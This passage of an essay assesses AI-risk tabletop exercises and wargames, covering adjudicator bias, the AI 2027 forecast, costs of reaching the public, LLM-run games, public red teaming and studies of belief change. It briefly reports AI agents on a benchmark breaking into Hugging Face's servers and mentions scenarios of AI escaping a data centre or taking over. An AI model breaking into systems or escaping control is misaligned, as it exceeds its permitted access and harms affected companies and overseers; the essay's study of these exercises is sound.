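Players can draw lessons about AI from rules that have nothing to do with it. Rubel observes that players take more risks than real commanders, because nobody dies and nothing happens after the last move. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost groups of landing ships they had left exposed. The same habit may help explain why no team in Intelligence Rising ever held back its most advanced AI because of safety concerns.

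Dice also teach a false lesson. Rubel recalls a classroom game in which a small fleet badly beat a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, a chance of about 3 in 10,000. One player protested that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". In Intelligence Rising, a roll decides whether the most advanced AI is safe, so two groups could make identical choices and get opposite endings.

The adjudicator may matter even more. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are the dominant players in a game, although designers wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. He thinks the usual methods break down on new problems with little experience or data behind them, which describes advanced AI well. A facilitator deciding whether an AI persuades people to let it out of a data centre relies mostly on existing beliefs, without the record of past battles that can inform a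 ruling on tank losses. Rubel adds that umpires sometimes decide what situation the next stage needs, then work backwards to what must have happened. He thinks such games can still reveal defects in a plan, but can't show who would win.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much changing the adjudicator changes an exercise's results. The exercise was about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripted players attempted 378 actions over nine games. Each action had a stated chance of success, which the adjudicator turned into a target number for a roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein then kept every die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator, comparing the original rulebook with AI judges that could adjust its numbers, AI judges that set their own, and a panel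 of four AIs.

In one case, a player gave an action a 60 per cent chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI judge working freely set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8. An organiser who checked only the success rate would have missed most of this. When Epstein ran the judges again on the same actions, the free judges changed 14 to 16 per cent of their own earlier outcomes, while those that started from the rulebook changed 3 to 6 per cent.

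These changes affected some of the exercise's conclusions. Under the rulebook, a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games, while other adjudicators put the figure as high as nine. That finding depended on 15 rulings. The finding that players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings and barely changed.

The players followed a script and the judges were AIs, so the test can't show how much human facilitators vary. Epstein, whose organisation made the exercise, also didn't try to measure which rulings were right. But anyone can check how many rulings a lesson depends on. The lesson in Intelligence Rising that companies race comes from many players' decisions, but a single dice roll may produce the lesson that a rushed AI turns out badly.

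Whoever leads the debrief then decides which events to treat as lessons, and often writes the report as well. In the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitators, who also designed Intelligence Rising and wrote up the results, acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The three were similar in age, gender and academic background, and regularly compared notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. If they believed that races lead to war, that belief could shape the game's rules, their rulings and the debrief, and then appear in the paper as a finding. They deserve credit for the admission, but readers still can't tell how much to discount the results.

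A different complaint about RAND's discussion exercises is that they produce little besides talk. Rubel doesn't count an event as a wargame, or give its results the same weight, if it produces nothing except what the participants said. He mentions an insiders' term, BOGSAT, for a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". RAND's two-hour sessions come close to this, although RAND mostly uses them to collect needs, and talk may be enough for that. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) makes a stronger claim that is harder to defend. It presents a game about AGI and geopolitics as a source of insight into how national leaders decide, but a game directly shows only how its players decide.

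Sponsors and bosses can also distort a game. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) says that some sponsors have already chosen an answer and want a game to advocate it. He once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play and seriously damage its results. He thinks the game's director should resist such people. That is difficult in an AI exercise when the organisation promoting a message also runs it, as in Fairfax County, where the organiser was campaigning for AI safety rules.

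### Event 201

An exercise can also mislead people who never took part. On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a pandemic exercise in New York. In its scenario, a fictional coronavirus spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. Within three months a real coronavirus was spreading in China. People online claimed that the organisers had predicted the pandemic, or even planned it, and in January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre had to explain publicly that the exercise had not been a prediction.

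The organisers had an ordinary reason for choosing a coronavirus, since the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown what one could do. They also made mock news broadcasts for the event, which included a session on dealing with false information, and streamed it online. Realistic material helps players take a scenario seriously, but a stranger may see a thirty-second clip with no introduction or debrief.

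Organisers of AI exercises should expect the same treatment. If AI agents attacked Los Angeles, somebody would find RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario and ask how RAND knew. Such rumours could do harm by directing suspicion at the people best prepared to help, and secrecy would probably make this worse. Organisers can take the easy precaution of labelling every video and handout as fiction and publishing their assumptions and the full list of scenarios in advance. This won't persuade a committed conspiracy theorist, but everyone else could check the rumours against the published material.

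### What a careful organiser can do

Defenders of wargames accept many of these criticisms. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises decision-makers to use wargames to learn rather than to prove things, partly because games about the future often involve weapons or opponents for which no data exist. This advice is sensible for an official whose analysts can check an idea afterwards, but someone who plays once at a public event will probably treat the lesson as proven or forget it.

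The sceptics' case is weaker against exercises that look for gaps in a plan. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally and couldn't expect it to arrive automatically. This was true regardless of how realistic the simulated disaster was.

Repeating a game with different players is the most common remedy. It helps with lucky dice and unusual players, but not with assumptions that every run shares, and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising shared many. Rubel also describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up, although the same senior experts kept attending and could repeat their views each time.

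Using several scenarios, as RAND does, works better if they differ on something important. An organiser who wanted to test her own beliefs would include one in which AI progress stalls or the safety measures work. She could give half the groups a hopeful scenario and half a grim one, then ask everyone the same questions. If each group thought its own ending more likely, the vividness of the scenarios would explain the difference better than evidence would.

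Before play starts, the facilitator could also say how likely she thinks the opening is, and how likely each main turn of the story is, given what came before. Multiplying these on a whiteboard takes a minute and shows players the probability of the whole story, the 33 per cent they would otherwise miss. The numbers would be guesses, but they are already implicit in the scenario.

An outside facilitator, ideally one who doubts the scenario, could run some of the sessions. If those sessions produced different lessons, the lessons probably came from the facilitator. Adding more referees would help less than one might expect. Epstein expected the four AI judges to disagree most on the rulings that were easiest to overturn, but found no such pattern. The judges could also report being unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

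Another article in War on the Rocks argues for human adjudicators because players can question their reasoning, whereas people often accept a computer's ruling without argument. This is a good reason to be cautious about the AI Futures Project's plan for an online game with no facilitator. But this argument only holds if players do question the human, and guests at a free event may be too polite, or know too little about AI, to do so.

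The debrief is the best place to invite objections. A facilitator could ask what was unrealistic before asking what players learned, and have each player name one event they would bet against. Downes-Martin wants directors to document changes that senior people force on a game, along with their likely effects. Players could get a similar record of the most important rulings and who made them. It is uncertain whether any of this would undo the effect of imagining an event on how likely it seems, because Carroll's students explained why an event might happen but were not asked why it might not.

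### Comparing scenarios with events

AI scenarios are now old enough to check against what happened. Intelligence Rising did well on the pace of progress, as its designers have said, but less well on who would drive it, so a player in 2020 could have come away watching the wrong companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while small start-ups led much of the most innovative work. The designers had expected a boom in AI products but not ChatGPT in particular, and the game didn't include the rise of companies that release their models openly.

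Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a stronger record. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be able to do in 2026, and Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* calls that prediction "shockingly accurate". This is a good reason to take his later forecasts seriously, though people hear more about forecasters who turned out to be right.

*AI 2027* is harder to assess because it combines a story with a statistical model. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it undeniably vivid and says parts remind him of a thriller. He also notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, suggests it spread widely because it paired a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The scenario's writers thought 2027 was plausible, but none of them thought it was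 the middle of the range of likely dates. A reader who has followed the story month by month can easily forget that distinction.

The same critique shows that the forecast depended heavily on the assumed shape of a curve, although readers might credit the result to data. The curve tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. In one version, the length starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years from any starting point. A Reddit user changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The forecast's median date moved to 2035, but the single most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still the middle of 2026.

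This was only one of several curves and methods in the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but argues that in places the critique demands too close a fit to past data.

A weak model's forecast can also turn out to be roughly right, and the forecasters' dates have since moved towards the story's. At one stage, even the AI Futures Project author with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the project's November 2026 update, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. The opening of their exercise, set in April 2027, now looks much less far-fetched than it did when titotal criticised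 the model. Forecasters should change their dates as evidence comes in, but players don't receive the updates and leave with the date in the version they played.

Cyberattacks happen in every run of the AI Futures exercise, and RAND wrote a scenario about AI agents that nobody controls. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the servers of an outside company, Hugging Face, on a far smaller scale than in either exercise. The designers were right that this kind of event could happen.

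The exercises were less accurate about how much people would know afterwards. In the AI exercise that Adler played, dice determined the AI's goals and one player knew them. After the real break-in, the agents' intentions were much harder to establish. The exercise that Epstein used is largely about what investigators could prove and what evidence others would accept. RAND's version was closer to the real case, since its players argue about who attacked and never learn what the agents want.

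A match like this answers the objection that a scenario is science fiction. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the story, because agents that can break into one company may still be unable to take over factories around the world. Matches also become likely once there are enough scenarios. If each of nine scenarios had a one in ten chance of resembling some later event, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did. To make the test fair, organisers would have to define a match and a miss beforehand, and then publish both. RAND could start now, because it set its crises 12 to 18 months ahead, and the dates in its earliest sessions are arriving.

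## Whether exercises can reach ordinary people

Sceptics and designers mostly argue about how exercises affect participants, but very few participants have been members of the public. Designers disagree about whether this can change. The AI Futures Project hopes for millions of online players, but Gruetzemacher has found that shorter and online versions of his game work less well. If he is right, shortening the exercises or putting them online to reach everyone would remove whatever made them work for a dozen well-informed people and a skilled facilitator.

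### Who has played

At least 39 of the 43 games in the Intelligence Rising study included people who worked in AI-related fields or were training for them. The conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members were worried about AI long before most people were.

RAND picks players for their careers and knowledge because it needs them to stand in for the president's security advisers. Shenk and colleagues drew the 119 players in the pandemic scenario from senior officials, analysts and subject experts. RAND says its hundreds of games prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

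The players furthest from AI were probably the animal welfare leaders in Warsaw and the emergency responders in Fairfax County. But they were experts too, and many had an organisation that could use what they learned.

It is hard to predict how the public would react to a tabletop exercise. Someone who works on AI already knows what model weights are and can spend the afternoon thinking about why companies race, whereas a beginner might spend it working out what the companies are racing to build. But a beginner also has more to learn, so the same game could teach her more.

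Designers have also struggled to give the public a part in the story. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a session of The Endgame, the 40-player game, in which three people played a team called "The Public". They did little but complain for two of the three rounds, then tried to overthrow the US government. The post, by a game designer who is new to AI safety, attributes this to the game's design. It suggests making spectators the public and letting them vote, start companies or join protest groups, so that governments and AI companies have to keep them happy. One commenter suggests having an online audience play the AI. Both changes would let more people take part in each session, and the first would let them practise things that ordinary people can do in real life.

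### What 100,000 players would cost

At 12 players per two-hour session, reaching 100,000 people, or about one American in 3,400, would take about 8,333 sessions and 16,667 facilitator hours. Girven counts 52 sessions in roughly the first year of RAND's exercises. At that pace, 8,333 sessions would take about 160 years.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it appears from these figures. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, facilitators would cost about $1.7 million before rooms, travel and preparation. That is $17 per player, about the price of a cinema ticket. Finding enough skilled facilitators is harder. To finish in a year, ten facilitators would each have to run 16 sessions a week, and few people can judge improvised moves well for 32 hours a week.

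Beginners probably need more help than experts, which raises the cost. The best example is TechEthos, an EU-funded project that made a game about new technologies for ordinary people. Its workshops had a facilitator at every table of up to seven people (Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues, *Ethical playgrounds*, 2026) and lasted four hours (Sahota, *Citizen awareness and attitudes towards emerging technologies*, 2023). The table compares three formats, assuming one facilitator for every 12 players in the first two.

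| Format | Players per facilitator | Length | Facilitator hours for 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's short exercise | 12 | 2 hours | 16,667 |
| Intelligence Rising | 12 | 4.5 hours | 37,500 |
| TechEthos workshop | 7 | 4 hours | 57,143 |

Volunteers could do much of this work if players went on to run sessions themselves. If one player from each session later runs five more, the first session leads to 5, then 25, then 125, and the total passes 8,333 in the seventh round. The Australian workplace kit relies on something similar, since anyone in the organisation can facilitate. But a facilitator in the seventh round would have learned the game through a chain of earlier facilitators rather than directly from the designer. That may be fine for a discussion of who holds the chatbot's password, but it is riskier for a game in which the facilitator has to decide what a superintelligence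 can do.

### Games for people who don't work on AI

TechEthos is the most serious attempt to take a game of this kind to the general public. Between December 2022 and March 2023, science centres and their partners ran 20 workshops for 321 people in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. About 30 per cent of the participants belonged to groups the project considered vulnerable, such as refugees, isolated elderly people and people with chronic illnesses. The organisers found them through associations those groups already trusted, and held one Swedish workshop in a care home.

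Participants play themselves as members of a "Citizen World Council". They look at three related technologies, discuss what excites and worries them about each, and vote one out. They then do the same with everyday uses of the technologies and with the ethical problems these might cause. Voting out a technology early removes later cards that depend on it. Each choice moves markers for social factors such as inequality, and when a marker reaches its limit, the council must agree unanimously on a response.

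Participants in this game practise forming and defending their own opinions, an opportunity that is often missing from games about presidents. One facilitator reported that young people from vulnerable groups had felt important during the game because it was the first time anyone had listened to them.

The game is much milder than the AI exercises, though, and nobody had to decide what to do about an AI that had escaped. Most of it was not about AI. Only 26 people played the version on language technology, such as chatbots, while the others discussed climate engineering, virtual reality or devices that read and influence the brain. Those 26 worried about misuse, unequal access and who would be accountable when so many companies had helped to build a system.

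Mehnert and colleagues wanted to learn what citizens value, not to teach them about a risk. They sorted 782 comments into 25 categories and used the results to inform ethical guidelines. They also surveyed participants before and after the workshop, but they don't report how the answers changed. Sahota gives only the results from the second survey, in which more than 70 per cent of participants were excited about how the technologies might develop and about half were at least slightly concerned. Participants may have felt the same way before the workshop.

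Even this careful recruitment mostly brought in people who were already interested. Curiosity about technology was the main reason 47.1 per cent of participants took part, while 16.2 per cent wanted a say in how it develops and 12.5 per cent had a passion for it. Participants also came with scenarios already in mind, and often mentioned films such as *Minority Report* and *The Matrix*. An exercise for the public has to deal with these stories, because a player who expects *The Matrix* may find a slow loss of control dull or fail to recognise it.

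Mehnert and colleagues think the approach would be difficult to scale up, partly because the analysis is laborious. An organiser who only wants to teach wouldn't have to code participants' comments, but would still need a facilitator for every seven people.

Universities are another way to reach people. In December 2024, HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, ran a three-hour game called Age of Intelligence for 30 students, teachers and other staff. Five teams played major powers and technology companies, and the richer economies had larger research budgets. Two more players were an environmental activist and an investigative journalist, roles that an ordinary person could more easily imagine holding. HvA also describes an earlier pilot in which players had personal goals that could conflict with their team's, and hats to help them get into character. Ten people filled in a questionnaire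 about the pilot, which is enough to improve a game but not to show what players learned.

Downloadable kits need no organiser. In *No Man's Land*, an eight-role game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, a television comedian wins the US presidency by promising to replace every government employee with AI. The players are company bosses and officials who have to deal with the consequences, and they face trade-offs such as jobs against productivity and safety research against faster progress. Anyone can get the kit, but Lux Capital designed the game for a meeting of senior military officers, politicians and technology executives in February 2024, where a professional comedian played the president and a production team made newspapers and briefing papers. People who play at home will not have the comedian, and probably none of them will know how the Pentagon buys software. The kit's page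 gives no results for either group.

People who use an exercise kit without experts still get the assumptions built into it. *No Man's Land* presents AI as a means by which the United States seeks military and economic dominance. A beginner may accept this as background, although an admiral can argue with it.

### Testing real systems

Unlike a tabletop exercise, public red teaming has no crisis to respond to, and nobody has to invent the failures because participants find them by trying to make an AI system misbehave. It has reached more people than most of these games, with much looser entry requirements.

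*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online event held in September and October 2024 and linked to a pilot programme of the US standards agency, NIST. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel assistant to make factual errors or suggest nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The team for a second event came from the 30 highest scorers and tested office software at a security conference. In a third event, held with the Singapore government, participants looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

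The organisers counted the AI systems' failures but did not measure what participants learned. They had also invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and regulators, so some of the 457 participants were not lay people. Still, the format has a clear advantage over written scenarios, because a participant who gets a meal planner to recommend something dangerous has seen a real failure and doesn't need to trust a scenario writer. If people learn more from real incidents than from games, they may learn more from half an hour of this than from an afternoon of role-play, at least about risks that today's systems already show.

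Letting people break a chatbot is much less useful for explaining larger dangers. Nobody can safely ask 457 volunteers to make an AI take over a power station, and people learn little about such a takeover from spoilers. An organiser could combine this approach with a tabletop exercise by letting people break a real chatbot for 20 minutes and then asking what would happen if a similar system ran the county's emergency line.

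### When a language model runs the game

Replacing the facilitator with a language model almost solves the cost problem. In the free online game about election misinformation, a single player chooses a role and pursues secret aims while trying to keep the public's trust. The model tells the story, plays everyone else and decides the consequences of the player's choices. The makers have invited feedback but have published no results. They doubt whether one person playing alone can experience the conflict between several people's plans, and whether an AI should do the scoring.

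*AgentBnB* reports results, though they concern cybersecurity and come from only four graduate students. It adapts a card game in which players uncover the four stages of a hidden attack. One person chooses how to investigate, AI teammates discuss the options, and an attempt succeeds on a roll of 11 or more on a 20-sided die. A separate AI tutor offers hints, which are supposed to become less specific as the player improves.

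The four students played for about an hour. On average, they rated their likelihood of using the AI version at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 2.25 for the physical cards, but they had no cards to try. They also had to imagine preparing alone for a job interview in a few days, which favoured the AI version because the card game needs a group and a facilitator. The study shows that the software works, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone learned from it. All four students got full marks on a three-question quiz, but nobody had tested them beforehand, and one failed a check on whether they were reading the questions.

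*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, by Hogan and Brennen (2024), goes further and describes games in which a model plays every part. In their test of an exercise about AI incidents, a company's chess robot breaks the finger of its seven-year-old opponent, and then employees complain that nobody told them about it. A small group of people might need 20 minutes or more for a full game, while the model finishes in under a minute. But Hogan and Brennen say the main benefit of human play is what the players learn. The public learns nothing from a game that only machines play, though it may help a researcher look for ideas.

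When one person plays with AI models in all the other roles, the first thing lost is negotiation. A model can make promises and break them, as players of Intelligence Rising do, but the player knows she can't betray it and that nobody will be angry with her in the coffee break. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* calls the human element the main value of The Endgame, and expresses doubt that 50 copies of an AI program could imitate a room of people who act on emotion as well as incentives. That is one designer's opinion, and models have become much better at playing characters. But even with a perfect imitation, a player wouldn't experience letting down a real person.

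A lone player may also lose the debrief. She can go over what surprised her with a model, perhaps at a less hurried pace than a tired facilitator would allow. But because no other person played China, she can't learn that China's player was frightened rather than aggressive.

The model may also have made China aggressive because of an instruction that the player never saw. Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. When they instructed both leaders to avoid war at all costs, 1 game in 20 ended in armed conflict. When they instructed both to put national aims first, even if it meant war, 14 in 20 did. Hogan and Brennen reasonably count this as a sign of realism, because personalities should affect the outcome, and they warn against trusting the exact numbers. A member of the public would see only one game, and a single sentence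 in its set-up could lead her to conclude that such crises usually end in war or that they hardly ever do.

The hardest problem is that models invent facts. In Hogan and Brennen's games, the model sometimes made up plans that no player had proposed. They argue that some invention is essential because a model can't tell a story without it. They got good results from a small model that could run on a gaming laptop, and today's best models should make such mistakes less often. But a player needs to know which parts of the story are meant to be true. If the narrator mentions a law that lets the president seize a data centre, someone playing alone can't tell whether that law exists, while in a room of 12 somebody might know, or at least ask.

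*AgentBnB* suggests a partial solution. Its tutor works in a separate window from the story and bases its hints on 77 web pages, with citations. A game about AI risk could similarly keep checked facts apart from the fiction. *AgentBnB*'s designers still worry about false answers, though, and people who tried the legal chatbot built by Gaikwad and colleagues rarely opened its citations. It would probably be safer to have experts write the important facts in advance and let the model improvise only the dialogue.

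Software has advantages besides lower cost. A player can go back, change one decision and see what happens, while a group that has just spent four hours on a game is unlikely to replay it. She could learn things from ten short runs that she can't from one long session. She can also ask basic questions without embarrassment. And software can record every ruling, as *AgentBnB* does with its chat and dice rolls, so outsiders can check for errors, which they can't do with a facilitator's spoken decisions.

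Hogan and Brennen's software lets people take any of the roles, so 12 neighbours could negotiate with each other while a model worked out the results. Someone could then join them for a 20-minute debrief. This would reduce the work for 100,000 players from 16,667 hours to about 2,800, while keeping the negotiation and much of the checking. It looks more promising than the solo game, though someone would still have to bring the 12 neighbours together in a room or video call.

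### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is based on the idea that the public should judge a technology, not just learn about it. Organisers choose participants by lot so that the group resembles the population. They usually pay participants, give them balanced evidence and experts to question, and ask them what should be done. An assembly doesn't need an invented crisis, so participants don't have to absorb one designer's view of the future.

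Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used a closely related method, the deliberative poll, for a forum on AI chatbots in October 2023. Meta, which makes such chatbots, sponsored the forum. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, talked in small groups by video, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Software moderated the small groups, for example by managing whose turn it was to speak. After the discussions, more participants thought AI had a positive impact. Majorities were willing to let chatbots use people's past conversations, as long as people knew about it.

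At Fairfax, by contrast, participants left more worried than when they arrived. Neither result shows which group was closer to the truth, because one discussed everyday chatbots and the other discussed attacks on emergency services. Whoever sets the agenda has a lot of influence in both formats, and in both cases the sponsor had an interest in the outcome. An assembly at least lets participants hear from experts who disagree, which few exercises do.

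The Stanford forum also shows that software can run a serious discussion for more than a thousand people. Moderating a discussion is much easier than adjudicating a game, since the moderator doesn't have to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds. But reading and talking may not convey how it feels to have two minutes to decide and no good options, which designers consider the point of playing. An assembly could combine the formats by playing a short exercise on its second day, after the briefings, and then questioning one expert who finds the scenario likely and another who doesn't.

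### How to test a mass format

To find out whether a mass format works as well as a small one, an organiser would have to compare them directly. She could invite people at random and pay them to take part, so that the players weren't mostly technology enthusiasts. She would then randomly assign them to play a scenario with a human facilitator, play an AI-run version of it, or read an article that tells the same story. A month later, everyone would answer the same questions, including factual ones, such as who has the authority to shut down a data centre. If the readers learned as much as the players, an article would be the cheapest way to reach a large audience.

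The results should include everyone assigned to a format, including those who quit early. Otherwise the online game would be judged only on the players who stayed. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, would take about 400 people in each group. The facilitated group would have to be larger, perhaps 600, because people in the same session influence each other's answers. That would mean running 50 sessions, about as many as RAND ran in its first year.

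A mass format could be worthwhile even if it had much less effect on each player. Suppose 1,000 hours of facilitation reach 6,000 people, and 30 per cent of them, or 1,800 people, learn who would be in charge in an AI emergency. If 100,000 people start an online game, a fifth of them finish it and a tenth of those finishers learn the same thing, it will have taught 2,000 people. But if 5 per cent of the 20,000 finishers came away believing in a law that the model had made up, the game would have misled 1,000 people, so the survey should test for false beliefs too.

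## Whether taking part changes what people believe

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for any AI tabletop exercise, whether for officials or the public. There is no randomised trial, and no survey that reports participants' answers to the same questions before and after. The Fairfax County exercise came close, but Reddish gives a percentage only for the start of the day.

The Intelligence Rising team may already have the missing numbers. According to CSER, the team surveys players before and after games and planned to publish work based on those surveys "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also announced a study based on surveys and interviews with players. Their paper came out in the journal *Futures* in February 2025, but the participant study doesn't seem to have followed, which may only mean that a small team is busy. Until that study appears, the claim that the game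 greatly changes players' beliefs rests on what three facilitators noticed.

The most detailed published survey of players covers Age of Intelligence, the Amsterdam game about AI and ethics. In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues surveyed 28 of the 30 people at a four-hour session. Eleven said they had learned something about AI and ethics, ten said a little, seven said nothing, and nobody said a lot. When asked whether they could now explain ways to reduce AI's ethical risks, 21 per cent said yes, 46 per cent said no, and the rest said they already could.

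Many of the same people still had a very good time, and one wrote "I had a blast!" The survey can't show much about belief, because Palha and colleagues surveyed people only after the game and asked about their knowledge of AI ethics, not how dangerous AI seemed. Some of the 28 had also helped to run the game by ruling on other people's moves.

*EduSOC* (2026) compares students' quiz scores from before and after they took part in a simulated security centre where AI systems help respond to cyberattacks. The quiz tested knowledge of security rather than beliefs about AI. The average score of 50 students rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10. Most of the gain came from 19 postgraduates in information security, whose average rose from 6.00 to 7.95. Eleven management students gained less than a tenth of a point on average, which implies an average gain of about 0.3 points for the 20 undergraduates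 in computing and management. The management students started with a higher average than the security postgraduates, so the quiz may not have measured expertise very well, and their small gain may not mean that the public would learn little.

### An hour at Harvard

The nearest evidence on beliefs about AI risk comes from a book talk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for the last 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

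Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the audience's answers before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if the companies developing it carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

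Most of the audience (54 people) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people went up and 6 went down. Moving by one range in the middle of the scale counts as about 20 percentage points, so the average reflects a third of the audience changing their answers noticeably, not everyone becoming slightly more worried.

| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
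|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers moved most, which is encouraging for efforts to reach the public, since newcomers resemble the public more than the other groups do. But the survey asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Those whose minds had just changed might have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would produce some of the same pattern. The evidence about experts is weaker still. None of the ten moved up, but there would be about an 8 per cent chance of that even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal.

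The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It probably is, but people can also update on bad arguments, and a persuasive speaker with a weak case would presumably make them more confident too.

At the Harvard talk, the speaker stated his conclusion and his reasons, and another person challenged them in front of the audience. In a tabletop exercise, which usually lasts at least twice as long, players draw their own conclusions from events that a designer arranged. Designers say that playing persuades people in a way that argument doesn't, so a successful hour of argument isn't evidence that exercises work. If anything, it raises the standard an exercise has to meet, because an afternoon of play that moved newcomers by 12 points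 would have done no better than a book talk.

The Harvard survey also had no comparison group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after an hour-long talk on astronomy, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have thought harder about an unfamiliar question the second time. Random wavering is a less likely explanation because it would move roughly as many people down as up.

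A comparison group drawn from the same audience would not solve the problem of who took part. About 180 people attended, and roughly half of them aren't among the 89. If none of the others changed their minds, the average change across the room was about 3 points. The audience was also unusually worried from the start. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2 per cent, though they weren't asked to assume that companies were unimpeded.

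*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, includes two comparison groups that a test of an AI exercise would also need. One group discusses an unrelated subject with the AI, such as cats versus dogs. This group is needed because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, whatever happens in between, and its answers show how large that drift is. The other group gets a single written message instead of a conversation, which shows whether talking adds anything to reading.

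### The As-If Machine

Two much larger experiments on making a distant risk feel real include both kinds of comparison. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after something has gone wrong. A participant answers questions about her circumstances, and the AI uses the answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect her and sketch a plot. She then continues the story herself, and when she pauses, the AI suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

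The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants wrote for roughly six minutes about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, 894 people wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first wrote about the risk with the As-If Machine. The second read an expert's story on the same subject, about a girl who recovers from cancer thanks to a new treatment or about the effects of a satellite attack. The third used the As-If Machine to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. Comparing the first two groups shows what personal writing adds to an ordinary story. Because the first and third groups both wrote with an AI, comparing them shows the effect of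 writing about the risk.

Everyone then answered questions about policy and about psychological closeness, meaning how near the risk felt to their own lives. The table gives the As-If Machine's advantage over each comparison group in standard deviations (SDs).

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
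| Closeness | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 SD means that the average person who wrote her own story would feel closer to the risk than about 64 of every 100 people who read the expert's story, compared with 50 for the average reader. If one writer and one reader were picked at random, the writer would feel closer to the risk about 60% of the time. Both figures assume that the answers follow a bell curve. An effect of this size is useful to someone trying to reach thousands of people, but it would be hard to notice in a room of 12.

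Subtracting one row of the table from another suggests that reading the expert's story, a short, ordinary text, also increased closeness by about 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites, compared with unrelated writing. These increases are more than half of the As-If Machine's total effect on closeness. The story had much less effect on attitudes, with a difference of about 0.13 SD for satellites and slightly less than zero for science funding.

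### Why attitudes moved less reliably

A person can feel that a risk could affect her without changing her mind about policy. Someone who wants a smaller government can accept that cuts might delay her own appointment and still support them. Her view depends on her values, what else the money could pay for, and whether she thinks more funding would help, and a story about her life addresses only some of these.

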